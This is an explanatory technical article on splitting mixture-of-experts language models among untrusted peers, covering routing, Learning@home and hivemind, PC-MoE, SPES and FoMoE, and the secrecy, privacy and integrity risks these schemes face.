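# Hosting mixture-of-experts layers on separate untrusted peers

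## What a mixture-of-experts layer is and how it can be split among peers

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of input. Several of the largest openly released language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, have this design. Because most of the model is idle at any moment, strangers could in principle train or run one together over the internet, each keeping some of the experts on a home computer. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed such a system, called Learning@home. Each machine is a peer, meaning a computer that belongs to someone the others have no reason to trust.

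### Weights, layers and experts

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and transforms it repeatedly, mostly by multiplying it by large tables of stored values called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the output is good, which is very expensive for a large model. After training, anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model, because the arithmetic itself is usually public knowledge.

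A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in an embedding table. The length of the vector is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers, each with two parts. Attention lets each token's vector take up information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its result to the incoming vector, so a layer that contributed nothing would leave the vector unchanged. At the end, an output layer turns the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Many models reuse the embedding table for this step, which is called tying the embeddings.

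A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single feed-forward network with several smaller ones, called experts. Researchers find that the experts divide the work less neatly than their name suggests. In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) warns that the idea of a "code expert" is an intuitive story, and that the choice of experts often follows word form, syntax and position in the text.

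That choice is the job of the router (the gating function, in Learning@home's vocabulary), a matrix with one column of numbers for each expert. Let x be a token's vector as it leaves attention. Multiplying x by the column for expert i gives a score, sᵢ. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest, and only those k experts run at all. A function called softmax converts the surviving scores into shares that are positive and add up to one. The layer's output y is the incoming vector plus the outputs of the chosen experts, each multiplied by its share:

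y = x + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Both sums include only the k chosen experts, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first and third experts run, with shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two require no computation.

An expert in a current language model typically consists of three matrices. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, give the usual form, which with shorter names for the matrices is:

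E(x) = [σ(xA) ⊙ (xB)] C

The matrices A and B each map the vector to the expert's inner width, σ is a fixed non-linear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position, and C maps the result back to the model's width. Liu and colleagues put the router's capacity orders of magnitude below that of the experts. They regard this as a flaw because such a small matrix has to summarise what every expert is good for. They trained models of up to about 870 million weights with no router, in which each expert activates when an internal score passes a threshold. Top-k routing is still the common practice in large models.

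Every token also passes through the shared layers, which do not depend on the router's choice. These are the embeddings, attention, normalisation (a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range) and the output layer. Some designs add experts that are always active, which also count as shared. DeepSeek-V3 has one always-active expert and 256 selectable ones, according to the survey by Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. Li notes that Qwen3's largest model has no always-active experts.

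### Two ways to cut a model

A large model does not fit on one home computer, so the participants have to cut it somewhere. Layer sharding gives each peer a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, and the peers form a pipeline. Expert sharding gives different peers different experts of the same layer. With 32 layers, 64 experts in each layer and four peers called A to D, the two arrangements look like this:

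```
LAYER SHARDING: each peer holds whole layers

text -> [A: layers 1-8] -> [B: layers 9-16]
     -> [C: layers 17-24] -> [D: layers 25-32] -> next token


EXPERT SHARDING: each peer holds 16 experts of every layer

text -> [trainer: attention and router of layer 1]
     -> expert 5 on peer A, expert 40 on peer C
     -> [trainer: weighted sum; attention and router of layer 2]
     -> expert 17 on peer B, expert 63 on peer D
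     -> [trainer: weighted sum; and so on up to layer 32]
     -> next token
```

The second arrangement needs a fifth machine, the trainer, which forms batches of text, runs attention and the router, and calls the other four. Peers A to D are then expert hosts, which store experts and run them on request.

Expert sharding, also called expert parallelism, is ordinary practice inside data centres. As Pan and colleagues describe it, each device sends its tokens' vectors to whichever devices hold the chosen experts and gets the results back. Peers on the internet lack the single owner and very fast network that those devices share. In the diagram, the pipeline crosses the internet three times on the way from text to prediction, while the expert version makes a round trip at each of the 32 layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), builds on pipelines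 because each participant then communicates only with its neighbours. However, Ryabinin and Gusev point out that a chain of stages stops if a single worker drops out, whereas a mixture can continue by leaving the missing expert out of the sum.

In a pipeline, the peers have similar roles because every stage contains some attention, some routers and all the experts of its layers. Expert sharding puts the attention, routers and embeddings on the trainer, so a peer that only hosts experts has none of them. One machine can be both trainer and expert host, however, and in Learning@home each worker has a gating function as well as experts.

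### An example model

This example uses a model with 32 layers, a width of 4096, 64 experts per layer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens with tied embeddings. Each expert has an inner width of 2048, so each of its three matrices has 4096 × 2048 entries. The parameter counts for attention and the routers follow *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which counts four square matrices per attention layer and one router column per expert.

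| Part | Calculation | Weights | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 × 64 × 3 × 4096 × 2048 | 51.5 billion | 95.06% |
| Attention | 32 × 4 × 4096 × 4096 | 2.1 billion | 3.96% |
| Embeddings | 128,000 × 4096 | 0.5 billion | 0.97% |
| Routers | 32 × 4096 × 64 | 8.4 million | 0.015% |
| Total | | 54.2 billion | 100% |

The table omits normalisation, which would add fewer than 0.3 million weights. The shared layers make up about 4.9% of the model. All 32 routers together have exactly as many entries as one of the three matrices inside a single expert, and the model has 2,048 experts. At two bytes per weight, the whole model takes up 108 gigabytes and the shared layers and routers together take up 5.4 gigabytes, so a trainer can be a fairly modest machine. Sani and colleagues likewise treat the overhead of copying complete routers to every site as negligible next to that of the experts.

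If k is 2, a token uses 2 of the 64 experts in each layer, which comes to 1.6 billion expert weights over the whole model. It also uses all 2.7 billion shared weights. The shared weights therefore make up more than 60% of the weights used for any one prediction, although they are only 4.9% of the weights stored.

The example's shared part, 4.9% of the weights, is in line with recent very large models. Every shared weight is active for every token, so the shared part cannot be larger than the active part. According to the figures Li collects, Kimi K2 activates 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights, so its shared layers hold at most 3.1% of them. The limit is 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28% for Mixtral 8×7B, an earlier model with eight large experts per layer. These limits are rough because developers count active weights in different ways. The example is a poor guide to small models. Sani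 and colleagues consider designs in which all the experts of a layer together are about as big as one ordinary feed-forward network. In those designs, experts and routers make up around 20% of a model with 150 million weights and just over 60% of one with 26 billion.

### Secrecy, privacy and integrity

In both arrangements in the diagram, no peer holds the whole model. People who promote these schemes often stress this, and it sounds reassuring, but it describes only what each machine stores at one moment. People want reassurance about three different worries, and each needs its own answer.

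The weights stay secret if no peer, or coalition of peers pooling what they hold, can end up with a working copy of the model. Long and colleagues argue that this matters economically because training a large model can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars, which contributors can earn back only if users have to come to the network for access. A group that trains a model to give it away doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it still faces the other two concerns.

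Splitting the model among peers does not by itself protect its weights, because peers can leave and rejoin. Long and colleagues describe an attacker who joins a pipeline, copies the stage it receives, leaves, and rejoins under a new name until it has collected every stage. Suppose the attacker controls 1% of the machines and the network keeps ten copies of each of four stages. At each random reassignment, the attacker has roughly a one-in-ten chance of receiving any particular stage. After thirty reassignments, the chance that it has held all four is about 80%. An attacker can collect the stages faster by posing as several peers at once. A single peer that loads one stage sees only that stage's weights, so *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) goes too far in claiming that running a proprietary model across participants' machines necessarily reveals its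 weights to every one of them. But a patient attacker can eventually collect all the weights unless the network does something to stop it. Long and colleagues propose continually changing the weights so that stages copied at different times no longer work together.

The size of a peer's share hardly affects the privacy of the text that the model processes, whether a user's prompt or a training document, because a peer has to receive the vectors it works on. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that a participant hosting some of the layers can recover the prompt from what the previous participant sends it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in standard language models two different prompts almost surely produce different internal vectors, and gives an algorithm that exploits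 this. The first token's vector depends only on the first token, so an attacker runs candidate tokens through the model until one gives a matching vector, then fixes that token and moves on to the second. For the example model, this takes at most 128,000 trials per position.

The attacker needs the layers below the point of interception to run the trials. A peer in the middle of a pipeline with secret weights lacks them, at least at first. Publishing the weights removes the need to keep them secret, but it also gives anyone access to those layers, which makes this attack on privacy easier.

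A model has integrity if it computes and learns what it should even when some peers are hostile or lazy. A peer needs only its own share of the model to do harm. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) observe in *SENTINEL* that workers in current pipeline schemes pass on unverified activations (the vectors that travel from layer to layer) and gradients (the correction signals that travel back during training). A worker could return a constant vector without computing anything, flip signs at random, or resend old results. The damage can start small and grow through later layers, so that an honest peer several stages later appears to be at fault. Their proposed defence uses trusted machines to check the results between stages, and assumes that workers at the first and last layers are honest and that fewer than half the workers at any stage are malicious. Splitting a model among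 peers does not provide any of these conditions.

A peer hosting a single expert can cheat in the same way. Whatever vector it returns goes into the sum, multiplied by that expert's share, which was 0.73 in the four-expert example above.

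## How Learning@home and hivemind place experts on volunteers' machines

Ryabinin and Gusev wanted to get around two problems with home computers, which are too small to hold large models and often disconnect. As a thought experiment, they considered a language model a thousand times the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Storing it would take 300 to 600 terabytes, and a high-end server with 16 graphics processors (GPUs) could hold 0.15% of it. They imagined volunteers contributing between a thousand and a million ordinary PCs, each with 2 to 12 gigabytes of GPU memory and a home internet connection. They expected 5 to 20% of the machines to fail at least once a day.

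Existing methods fitted this scenario badly. In data parallelism, every machine holds the whole model, so the model can't outgrow one machine's memory. A pipeline can hold a larger model but needs every stage to stay up. Ryabinin and Gusev also considered federated learning, in which people's devices keep their own data and send encrypted updates. They rejected it for training large models because the encryption needs several workers at once and its overhead grows with the square of their number. Their list of desired properties covers model size, throughput, scalability, fault tolerance, joining mid-run and modest network use, but not secrecy of the weights or privacy of the data.

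### The shared address book

If a layer's experts are spread across thousands of machines, a trainer needs to know which machine holds each expert. No single volunteer could keep such a list up to date, so Learning@home puts it in a distributed hash table (DHT), a dictionary that the peers store jointly and any participant can read and write. It uses Kademlia, a common type of DHT that BitTorrent also uses.

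Every peer has a random identifier. To store an entry, a peer hashes the entry's key, which turns it into a random-looking number, and asks the few peers whose identifiers are closest to that number to keep the entry. Kademlia measures closeness by writing both numbers in binary, putting a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match, and reading the result as a number. Suppose a key hashes to 1011 and three peers have the identifiers 1010, 1101 and 0011. The differences are 0001, 0110 and 1000, or 1, 6 and 8 in decimal. If two peers keep each entry, peers 1010 and 1101 keep this one.

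Anyone who wants the entry later repeats the calculation and looks for the same peers. Each peer knows only a few others directly, so it asks them for peers closer to the target, asks those in turn, and stops when it can get no closer. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of peers. It is about 13 for 10,000 peers and 20 for a million.

### Finding experts on a grid

An ordinary router has one column for each expert. With a million experts and a width of 4096, it would have 4.1 billion weights and would compute a million scores for every input. Ryabinin and Gusev instead place the experts on a grid with d dimensions and M positions along each. An expert's name is its list of coordinates, (u₀, u₁, …), and the router consists of d small matrices, g₀, g₁ and so on. Each matrix gives a score to every position along its own dimension. The score of expert f for the input x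 is the sum of the scores of its coordinates:

g(x, f) = g₀(x)[u₀] + g₁(x)[u₁] + … = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)[uᵢ]

The square brackets select one entry from a list of M scores. A 1000 × 1000 grid can hold a million experts, but its router needs only 2,000 columns, or 8.2 million weights at a width of 4096.

The saving limits how the router can rank experts, because experts that share a coordinate also share part of their score. On a two-dimensional grid, the scores of experts (1,1) and (2,2) always add up to the same total as those of (1,2) and (2,1). The router therefore can't rank both of the first pair above both of the second, even when that would suit the input best.

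Some of the grid is empty on purpose, to leave room for new volunteers, and some experts will be offline. The trainer therefore has to find good experts that actually exist. Each host announces its experts in the DHT under their full names, and also under every prefix of the name. In Ryabinin and Gusev's own example, a layer called "ffn" has six experts, and the DHT holds these entries:

| Key | Value |
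|---|---|
| ffn.1.* | 3 |
| ffn.2.* | 1, 2, 6 |
| ffn.3.* | 2, 5 |
| The full name of each of the six experts, such as ffn.1.3 | The address of the server that hosts that expert |

Each entry also has a timestamp. Hosts repeat their announcements at regular intervals, and a trainer ignores an entry that is older than one interval.

The trainer uses beam search, which goes through the grid one dimension at a time and keeps only the k best partial names at each step. Suppose k is 2 and, for some input, the first matrix gives 1.2 to position 1, 0.9 to position 2, 0.4 to position 3 and negative scores to the rest. The trainer keeps positions 1 and 2, looks up "ffn.1.*" and "ffn.2.*" in the DHT and learns that experts 1.3, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.6 exist. Suppose the second matrix gives 0.3 to position 1, 0.7 to position 2, −0.5 to position 3, 2.0 to position 5 and 0.1 to position 6. The total scores are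 0.7 for expert 1.3, 1.2 for 2.1, 1.6 for 2.2 and 1.0 for 2.6. The trainer picks 2.2 and 2.1 and makes two more lookups to get their addresses.

With these numbers, the search misses the best expert, 3.5. It would have scored 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the trainer dropped position 3 in the first step. Ryabinin and Gusev define the layer's output using the k best experts, so beam search only approximates it. A trainer could make such misses rarer by keeping more than k partial names, but this would require more lookups.

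The trainer sends the input to the two hosts and waits. When both outputs arrive, it uses softmax to convert the scores 1.6 and 1.2 into shares of 0.60 and 0.40, as in any mixture of experts, and takes the weighted average of the outputs. If the host of expert 2.1 has crashed or takes too long, the trainer leaves that expert out and recalculates the shares so that they add up to 1, which here gives expert 2.2 a share of 1. Ryabinin and Gusev expect a model trained this way to learn experts with overlapping abilities, so that it depends less on any single machine.

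### Forward and backward requests

A volunteer's machine runs three programs: a trainer, a runtime and a DHT node. The runtime holds the machine's experts and answers requests from any trainer, and it is the only one of the three that uses the GPU, while the DHT node keeps the records.

A forward request contains input vectors, and the runtime returns the expert's output without changing the expert. After the last layer, the trainer measures the prediction error and works back through the layers. For each expert it used, it sends a backward request with the original inputs and the gradient (the correction signal) for the expert's output. The runtime returns the gradient for the inputs, which the trainer needs for the layer below, and immediately updates the expert's weights with a step of gradient descent. The trainer never handles those weights, so a stranger who can send backward requests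 can alter an expert without having a copy of it.

The backward request includes the inputs again because the runtime discards its intermediate results after the forward request and recalculates them for the backward one, a technique called gradient checkpointing. This adds about a third to the computation. Without it, the GPU's memory would fill up with batches waiting for their backward pass. In Ryabinin and Gusev's tests with transformer layers, throughput without checkpointing was about nine times lower at a delay of 100 milliseconds.

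One Learning@home benchmark sends an expert 2,048 vectors of width 1024 at a time, which is 8.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. The forward request moves 8.4 megabytes in each direction, and the backward request sends 16.8 megabytes to the host and returns 8.4. Each batch therefore moves 42 megabytes between a trainer and one expert, whose weights take up about 100 megabytes. Ryabinin and Gusev report using 100 to 200 megabits per second in their throughput tests, which is a whole home connection in many cities. They suggest sending 8-bit numbers as one remedy, which would cut the traffic to a quarter.

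Trainers start new batches before earlier ones finish, and a single trainer can have hundreds under way. This keeps trainers busy despite network delay, but it makes gradients stale because other trainers may change an expert between its forward and backward requests. Ryabinin and Gusev argue that mixtures suffer less from this than ordinary networks because two inputs seldom use the same experts. If a router picked 2 of 64 experts at random, two inputs would share an expert about 6% of the time. The advantage is smaller for large batches of text, which use many more experts.

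### Who holds which weights

Each host keeps the weights of its own experts. According to the paper, the host also regularly saves the latest weights to the DHT, so that when a machine leaves, another can retrieve its weights and replace it. Any participant can read the DHT and therefore obtain the weights of every expert.

The prototype code doesn't seem to store experts' weights in the DHT. In Learning@home's *learning at home*, the repository for the paper's experiments, the server thread that reports to the DHT sends only the experts' names and the server's address and port. The prototype's README, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome* index of open-source software, mentions the server periodically uploading experts to the DHT, but it also describes the DHT as a store of metadata.

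Saving the weights of a large model this way would also strain a home connection. In the 54-billion-weight example model, one expert takes up 50 megabytes, and a peer with 16 experts in each of the 32 layers holds 26 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, uploading one copy would take 34 minutes. If ten peers kept each entry, the upload would take almost six hours, and the saved weights would be that far out of date whenever a machine failed.

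Every worker also has its own router, and thousands of routers need some way to stay alike, which Ryabinin and Gusev do not describe. In the prototype's README, a client creates a new router from a few settings, such as the width, the size of the grid and k, and starts training through it. The documentation of hivemind, the library that grew out of the prototype, calls the equivalent part a "local gating function" (Hivemind) and lists no setting for copying or averaging it between trainers. Without copying or averaging, each trainer's router would develop separately, and an expert would get inputs from many routers that select it for different kinds of input. Hivemind has a separate feature that averages weights among peers. A user could apply it to the routers, and also to the embeddings and the output layer, which the trainer needs to turn text into vectors and to measure the error.

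Volunteers' machines can run attention as well as feed-forward layers. In Learning@home's language-model test, each expert was a complete transformer layer with its own attention. If attention uses four square matrices, as in the example model, it makes up nearly half of such an expert's weights. In this design, the trainer keeps little besides the router, the embeddings and the output layer.

An expert that contains attention needs all the tokens of a sequence at once, so the router can't send each token to a different place. Hivemind's router averages the sequence's input vectors and uses the average to choose hosts for the whole sequence. The chosen hosts then receive the vectors of every token in it.

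### The 2020 experiments

Ryabinin and Gusev kept their experiments small to make them easy to reproduce. They first tested whether Learning@home could keep its GPUs busy despite slow connections. They divided 224 identical blocks, which were feed-forward blocks in some runs and transformer layers in others, among four GPUs and added a random delay after each block. With 64 trainer processes sending requests, Learning@home kept nearly the same throughput at average delays approaching 200 milliseconds, while the throughput of ordinary model parallelism, in which each batch passes through a chain of machines, fell quickly.

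They then rented three cloud machines, in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe, with an average delay of 92 milliseconds between them. They measured throughput in samples per second:

| Method | Feed-forward blocks | Transformer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model parallelism | 7.23 | 0.01 |
| Learning@home | 300.8 | 0.68 |

Learning@home was 42 times faster for feed-forward blocks and closer to 70 times faster for transformer blocks, though the transformer baseline figure is too small for a precise comparison. Each transformer sample is a sequence of 512 tokens, so the three machines together processed about 350 tokens per second.

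These numbers mostly measure the benefit of working on many batches at once, which a pipeline can also do. Long and colleagues cite newer methods that overlap communication with computation and compress the traffic between stages, and by 2026 they consider pipeline training over slow networks well established. The throughput figures also leave out the search for experts, because the prototype's scripts start the server without a DHT and the user gives the client a list of addresses.

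Ryabinin and Gusev timed the search separately, with DHT nodes in the same cloud regions. Finding the top four experts for a batch of 64 inputs took 317 milliseconds with 100 nodes, 528 with 1,000 and 764 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase added between 200 and 240 milliseconds, matching the logarithmic growth the design predicts. Each layer's router needs the output of the layer below, so the searches must run one after another. At 764 milliseconds each, a 32-layer model would spend 24 seconds searching in each forward pass, unless trainers cached earlier results. Asynchronous training can tolerate that delay, but it is too long to wait for each word of a chatbot's reply.

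Their next experiment tested whether a model still learns when gradients arrive late. The models had to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard, easy dataset. The experiment compared a plain feed-forward network with three mixtures, each using four experts per layer and about as much computation as the plain network. According to the prototype's README, the mixtures had 64, 256 and 4,096 experts over four layers. In the slow setting, each of 64 workers had an average delay of one second per batch. Longer delays made learning harder for all the models but affected the mixtures much less, especially the largest.

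In another run on MNIST, each expert failed to respond 10% of the time. If failures were independent, about 81% of forward passes through the four layers of four experts would have lost at least one expert. The README recommends running these learning experiments in an emulator to avoid interference from other programs and the network.

The last experiment trained a Transformer-XL language model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text. The baseline had 16 layers of width 400. The mixture had 256 experts, 16 in each layer, and each expert was a transformer layer of width 200. Halving the width cuts the computation to roughly a quarter, so using four experts per layer took about as much computation as the baseline. There were 32 trainers, an average delay of one second and a 10% failure rate. Ryabinin and Gusev found the same pattern as on MNIST, and here the failures even improved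 the mixture's results. They explain this as a form of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not memorise its data.

The explanation is plausible for so small a dataset, but it gives little reason to expect an improvement in a model that trains on trillions of words and has much less opportunity to memorise them. The experiments also simulated only one kind of failure, in which the expert doesn't respond and the trainer leaves it out. None of them tested a host that returns a wrong vector. The NeurIPS reviewers at first thought Ryabinin and Gusev's experiments were limited, but accepted the paper after the two replied.

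### The hivemind library

Ryabinin, Gusev and others turned the prototype into hivemind, an open-source library for PyTorch. They last updated the prototype in November 2020, and they recommend hivemind for practical use in its README. In hivemind's expert module, a server process on the host's machine holds one or more experts and announces them to the DHT, every 30 seconds by default. On the trainer's machine, a class called RemoteExpert stands in for a single expert hosted elsewhere. A programmer can use it like any local part of a neural network, and it sends the forward and backward requests in the background.

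RemoteMixtureOfExperts is the full DMoE layer, including the local router, beam search and averaging. Its settings fix how many experts to call, how many must respond, and how long to wait for the others after that. By default, one response is enough. An optional check, off by default, detects infinite or undefined numbers in the inputs and outputs, but it would not detect a wrong answer made of finite numbers. Another variant follows Switch Transformers, a Google design that sends each input to only one expert. If that expert does not respond, the layer returns its input unchanged.

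The library also saves experts differently from the paper. According to the Hivemind server documentation, the server publishes the status of its experts to the DHT and saves their weights to a directory, from which it can reload them. A volunteer who wants to take over a lost expert therefore needs the files from that directory, and without them would presumably start from untrained weights. A server answers three kinds of request, none of which returns the weights: forward, backward, and requests for information about the expert, such as its input shapes.

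| Part of the model | Who holds it in the paper | Who holds it in hivemind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert weights | The expert host, with copies in the DHT | The expert host, with copies in a directory |
| Router | Every worker | Every trainer |
| Embeddings and output layer | The trainer | The trainer |
| Attention | The expert host, in the language-model test | The expert host if the experts are transformer layers, otherwise the trainer |
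| Names and addresses of experts | Peers in the DHT | Peers in the DHT |

Work on hivemind has slowed but not stopped. Ecosyste.ms' *hivemind* page, using 2025 figures, lists 24 changes by seven people in a year, out of 584 in the project's lifetime. The library had about 125,000 downloads in a month, but this is weak evidence of how much people use the expert module, because hivemind also does several other things. An early *Quick start* (Hivemind) guide is built around remote experts, while in the main example of the later *Quick Start* (Hivemind), peers train copies of a small image classifier and average their weights, so each peer holds the whole model.

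Nobody seems to have trained a large mixture-of-experts model with the module. The projects listed in hivemind's README include Petals, which runs and fine-tunes language models with more than 100 billion weights, a text-to-image model, and language models for Arabic and Bengali, but none is described there as a mixture of experts. Users are invited to add projects to the list, so a successful large run would probably have appeared there. The main evidence that the design can train a language model is still the WikiText-2 experiment, which used simulated delays and failures.

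Long and colleagues, of Pluralis Research, write that hivemind, Petals, SWARM and Tasklets, four systems for decentralised training and inference, "have no mechanism to prevent model extraction". This is true of hivemind's expert module, unsurprisingly, since Ryabinin and Gusev designed the scheme to get around memory limits and failing machines. A volunteer who hosts an expert has its weights on their own computer and can copy them at any time, and the library doesn't change the weights in a way that would make old copies useless.

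## Newer schemes in which each peer trains only some experts

A Learning@home trainer sends vectors across the internet for every expert it calls, and must wait for the results before starting the next layer. Four newer schemes also don't require any peer to train all the experts. PC-MoE still sends activations to whichever machine holds the expert. In the other three, SPES, FoMoE and Parallax, each peer trains its own experts locally, and the peers exchange weights at intervals. Training locally between exchanges reduces the bandwidth needed, but it also changes what each participant ends up holding.

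### PC-MoE: activations travel and experts stay put

*PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) describes a way for several organisations with small GPUs and private datasets to fine-tune one mixture-of-experts model together. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small amount of new text.) Each party keeps its own training data and its own copy of the shared layers and the complete router. The parties split only the experts. With eight parties, each hosts an eighth of the experts and runs them for any party that requests it.

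The parties take turns training, each for a set number of batches, in an order that changes every cycle. During a party's turn, its router can choose any expert in the pool. Forward and backward requests to the other parties' experts work much as in Learning@home.

The parties never average their shared layers or routers, so they start from identical copies and finish with eight different ones, all calling a single set of experts. No party can run the trained model alone, because using it requires the same remote calls as training it. The parties pool their memory and data but gain little speed, because they take turns and train on only one party's text at a time.

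Zhang, Ding and Low give two conflicting accounts of what happens after an expert has run. In their text, the vector stays on the expert's host, which feeds it into its own next layer and router and passes it on only when that router picks an expert elsewhere. In their pseudocode, the host returns the expert's output to the calling party, which computes the weighted sum. The pseudocode is easier to make sense of. If a token uses two experts on different hosts, some machine has to add their outputs. Attention also needs the vectors of earlier tokens, which the version in the text would scatter over several machines. The difference matters for privacy too, because in the text's version other parties run whole layers on someone else's data.

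They tested the scheme with eight parties on seven benchmarks, using a model with 16 expert layers in which the experts held 93% of the trainable weights. These are the simple averages of the seven accuracy scores, with one benchmark shown separately:

| Training method | Average accuracy | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.8% | 32.5% |
| Each party alone, on its own data | 38.1% | 39.1% |
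| PC-MoE | 40.1% | 46.3% |
| One model trained on everyone's data | 40.7% | 47.5% |

PC-MoE gets most of the benefit of pooling the data, although that benefit is small and more than half of it comes from SuperGLUE. On one benchmark, MMLU-Redux, the parties did slightly better training alone. The memory saving is larger and more consistent. Each party's peak GPU memory averaged 34% of what it needed when training alone, ranging from 18% to 49% across tasks. Zhang, Ding and Low count rounds of training but give no figures for network traffic or elapsed time, so their results don't show whether the scheme would be practical over home connections.

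They claim to protect each party's training data, its labels and its own layers, under two assumptions. The first is that the parties are semi-honest, meaning that everyone follows the protocol but some may pool what they see. The second is that large coalitions are rare, with each additional member multiplying the probability by a fixed factor, such as one half. This may be reasonable for eight companies that have signed a contract. On an open network, one person can register as many peers as they like, so a coalition of five may be no rarer than a coalition of two.

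### Why the other schemes send weights

Durbin (2026), in *Parallax*, an unreviewed draft report, estimates the traffic of ordinary expert sharding. If the router spreads tokens evenly over the experts, the number of bytes that must cross the network in each training step is at least:

2 × L × T × k × (1 − 1/C) × d × b

L is the number of mixture-of-experts layers, T the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts per token, C the number of peers, d the length of the vector that an expert receives, and b the number of bytes per value. The factor 2 covers the trip out and back, and 1 − 1/C is the fraction of calls that go to another peer. For the 20-billion-weight model that Durbin trained with four peers, L was 16, T was 524,288, k was 16, d was 768 and b was 2, which gives 309 gigabytes per step. The formula covers only the forward pass, and the gradients would double the total.

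Each of the four peers would have to upload about 77 gigabytes for the forward pass of a single step. At 100 megabits per second, that would take 1.7 hours, and the 15,000 steps of Durbin's run would take almost three years. Starting new batches before earlier ones finish, as Learning@home trainers do, keeps peers busy during network delays but doesn't reduce the amount of data they have to send.

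DiLoCo is a widely used earlier method for training ordinary models over slow connections. Each site trains a complete copy of the model on its own data for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. This greatly reduces traffic, but every site still has to store, train and send the whole model. SPES, FoMoE and Parallax each remove part of that burden by treating the experts differently from the shared layers.

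### SPES: every node stores the model but trains only part of it

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPES (Sparse Expert Synchronization). Every node stores the whole model but trains only the shared layers, the router and its own experts, using the other experts without changing them. This saves memory because a weight takes up more room when it is being trained than when it is only stored. With AdamW, a common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), each weight in training needs a gradient and two running averages as well as the weight itself.

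Every 50 or 100 steps, each node uploads the parts it trained. A server averages the versions of the shared layers and routers, takes each expert from the one node that trained it, and sends the complete new model to all nodes.

The main demonstration trained a model with 2.1 billion weights on 16 nodes, each with a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Every layer had 16 experts, one for each node. Each node trained about 0.7 billion weights, so in each round it uploaded 0.7 billion and downloaded 2.1 billion. The total, 2.8 billion, is one third less than DiLoCo's 4.2 billion. Memory use fell from 55 to 35 gigabytes per node. The shared layers and router make up about 0.6 billion of the 0.7 billion weights each node trains, so splitting the experts more finely would save little more.

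The nodes communicated over Ethernet at 17 gigabits per second, 170 times as fast as a 100-megabit home connection. SPES might still work over the slower connection. At four bytes per weight, a home node would need about 15 minutes for each exchange, but it would spend hours between exchanges processing some 50 million tokens at a few thousand tokens per second.

In SPES, each expert learns only from the text on its own node. When another node's router chooses that expert, the expert helps to process the token but learns nothing from it. With 16 nodes, an expert therefore misses about 15/16 of the tokens it could have learned from. To compensate, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues blend similar experts early in training. Every 300 steps for the first 12,500 steps, they move each expert's weights part of the way towards the average of the four experts most similar to it. The fraction starts at a tenth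 and shrinks to zero, so that experts can specialise later.

In a comparison using a model with about a billion weights and 50 billion tokens of text, SPES averaged 50.95% on eight benchmarks, against 50.02% for ordinary centralised training and 49.79% for DiLoCo. Without the blending, SPES scored 48.99%, the lowest of the four. Gaps of a point or two could easily change with another random starting point, so the safest conclusion is that the methods performed about equally well.

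Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also trained two larger models. One has about 7 billion weights and was trained from scratch on four nodes with eight GPUs each. It scored 43.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about the same as a centrally trained model of similar size that was trained on twice as much text. The other has 9 billion weights and started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that was already trained. They made eight copies of each of its feed-forward networks and added random noise. The resulting model scored 57.3% after training, compared with 55.1% for Qwen3-1.7B itself in their comparison.

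Every node in SPES receives the entire model at every exchange, so the weights are not secret from any participant. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues aim to save memory and traffic without losing quality. Their scheme relies on a server to combine what the nodes send, and on the nodes to send honest uploads.

### FoMoE: every site stores only some experts

In FoMoE, each site stores only the experts it trains. Sani and colleagues use an overlap factor to set how many sites hold each expert. If eight sites train a model with 64 experts per layer, an overlap factor of 2 gives each site 16 experts per layer, and an overlap factor of 8 gives every site all 64, as in DiLoCo.

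Sites that hold the same expert must average their versions of it. By Sani and colleagues' formula, averaging an expert among O sites requires each site to send 2(O − 1)/O times the expert's size. With an overlap of 8, each site sends the equivalent of 112 experts for every layer. With an overlap of 2 it sends 16, and with an overlap of 1 it sends none, because no other site holds the same experts. The sites still average all the shared layers.

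A central server decides which site gets which experts. In fixed placement, they stay there for the whole run. In random placement, the server reshuffles them periodically, which exposes each expert to more of the data but also passes its weights to new sites. With eight sites and an overlap of 2, an expert that a site receives in a reshuffle has a 75% chance of being one it didn't already hold. The optimiser's running averages don't move with the expert, so the new site has to restart them and raise the learning rate gradually.

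In the simpler of two router designs, each site's router has columns only for the experts that the site holds, so it can select only those. In the other, every site has the full router, which may select an expert that the site doesn't hold. Sani and colleagues call such an expert a "ghost expert". The site doesn't fetch or replace it, and the token skips that expert's computation. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a site with a quarter of the experts does a quarter of the usual expert computation.

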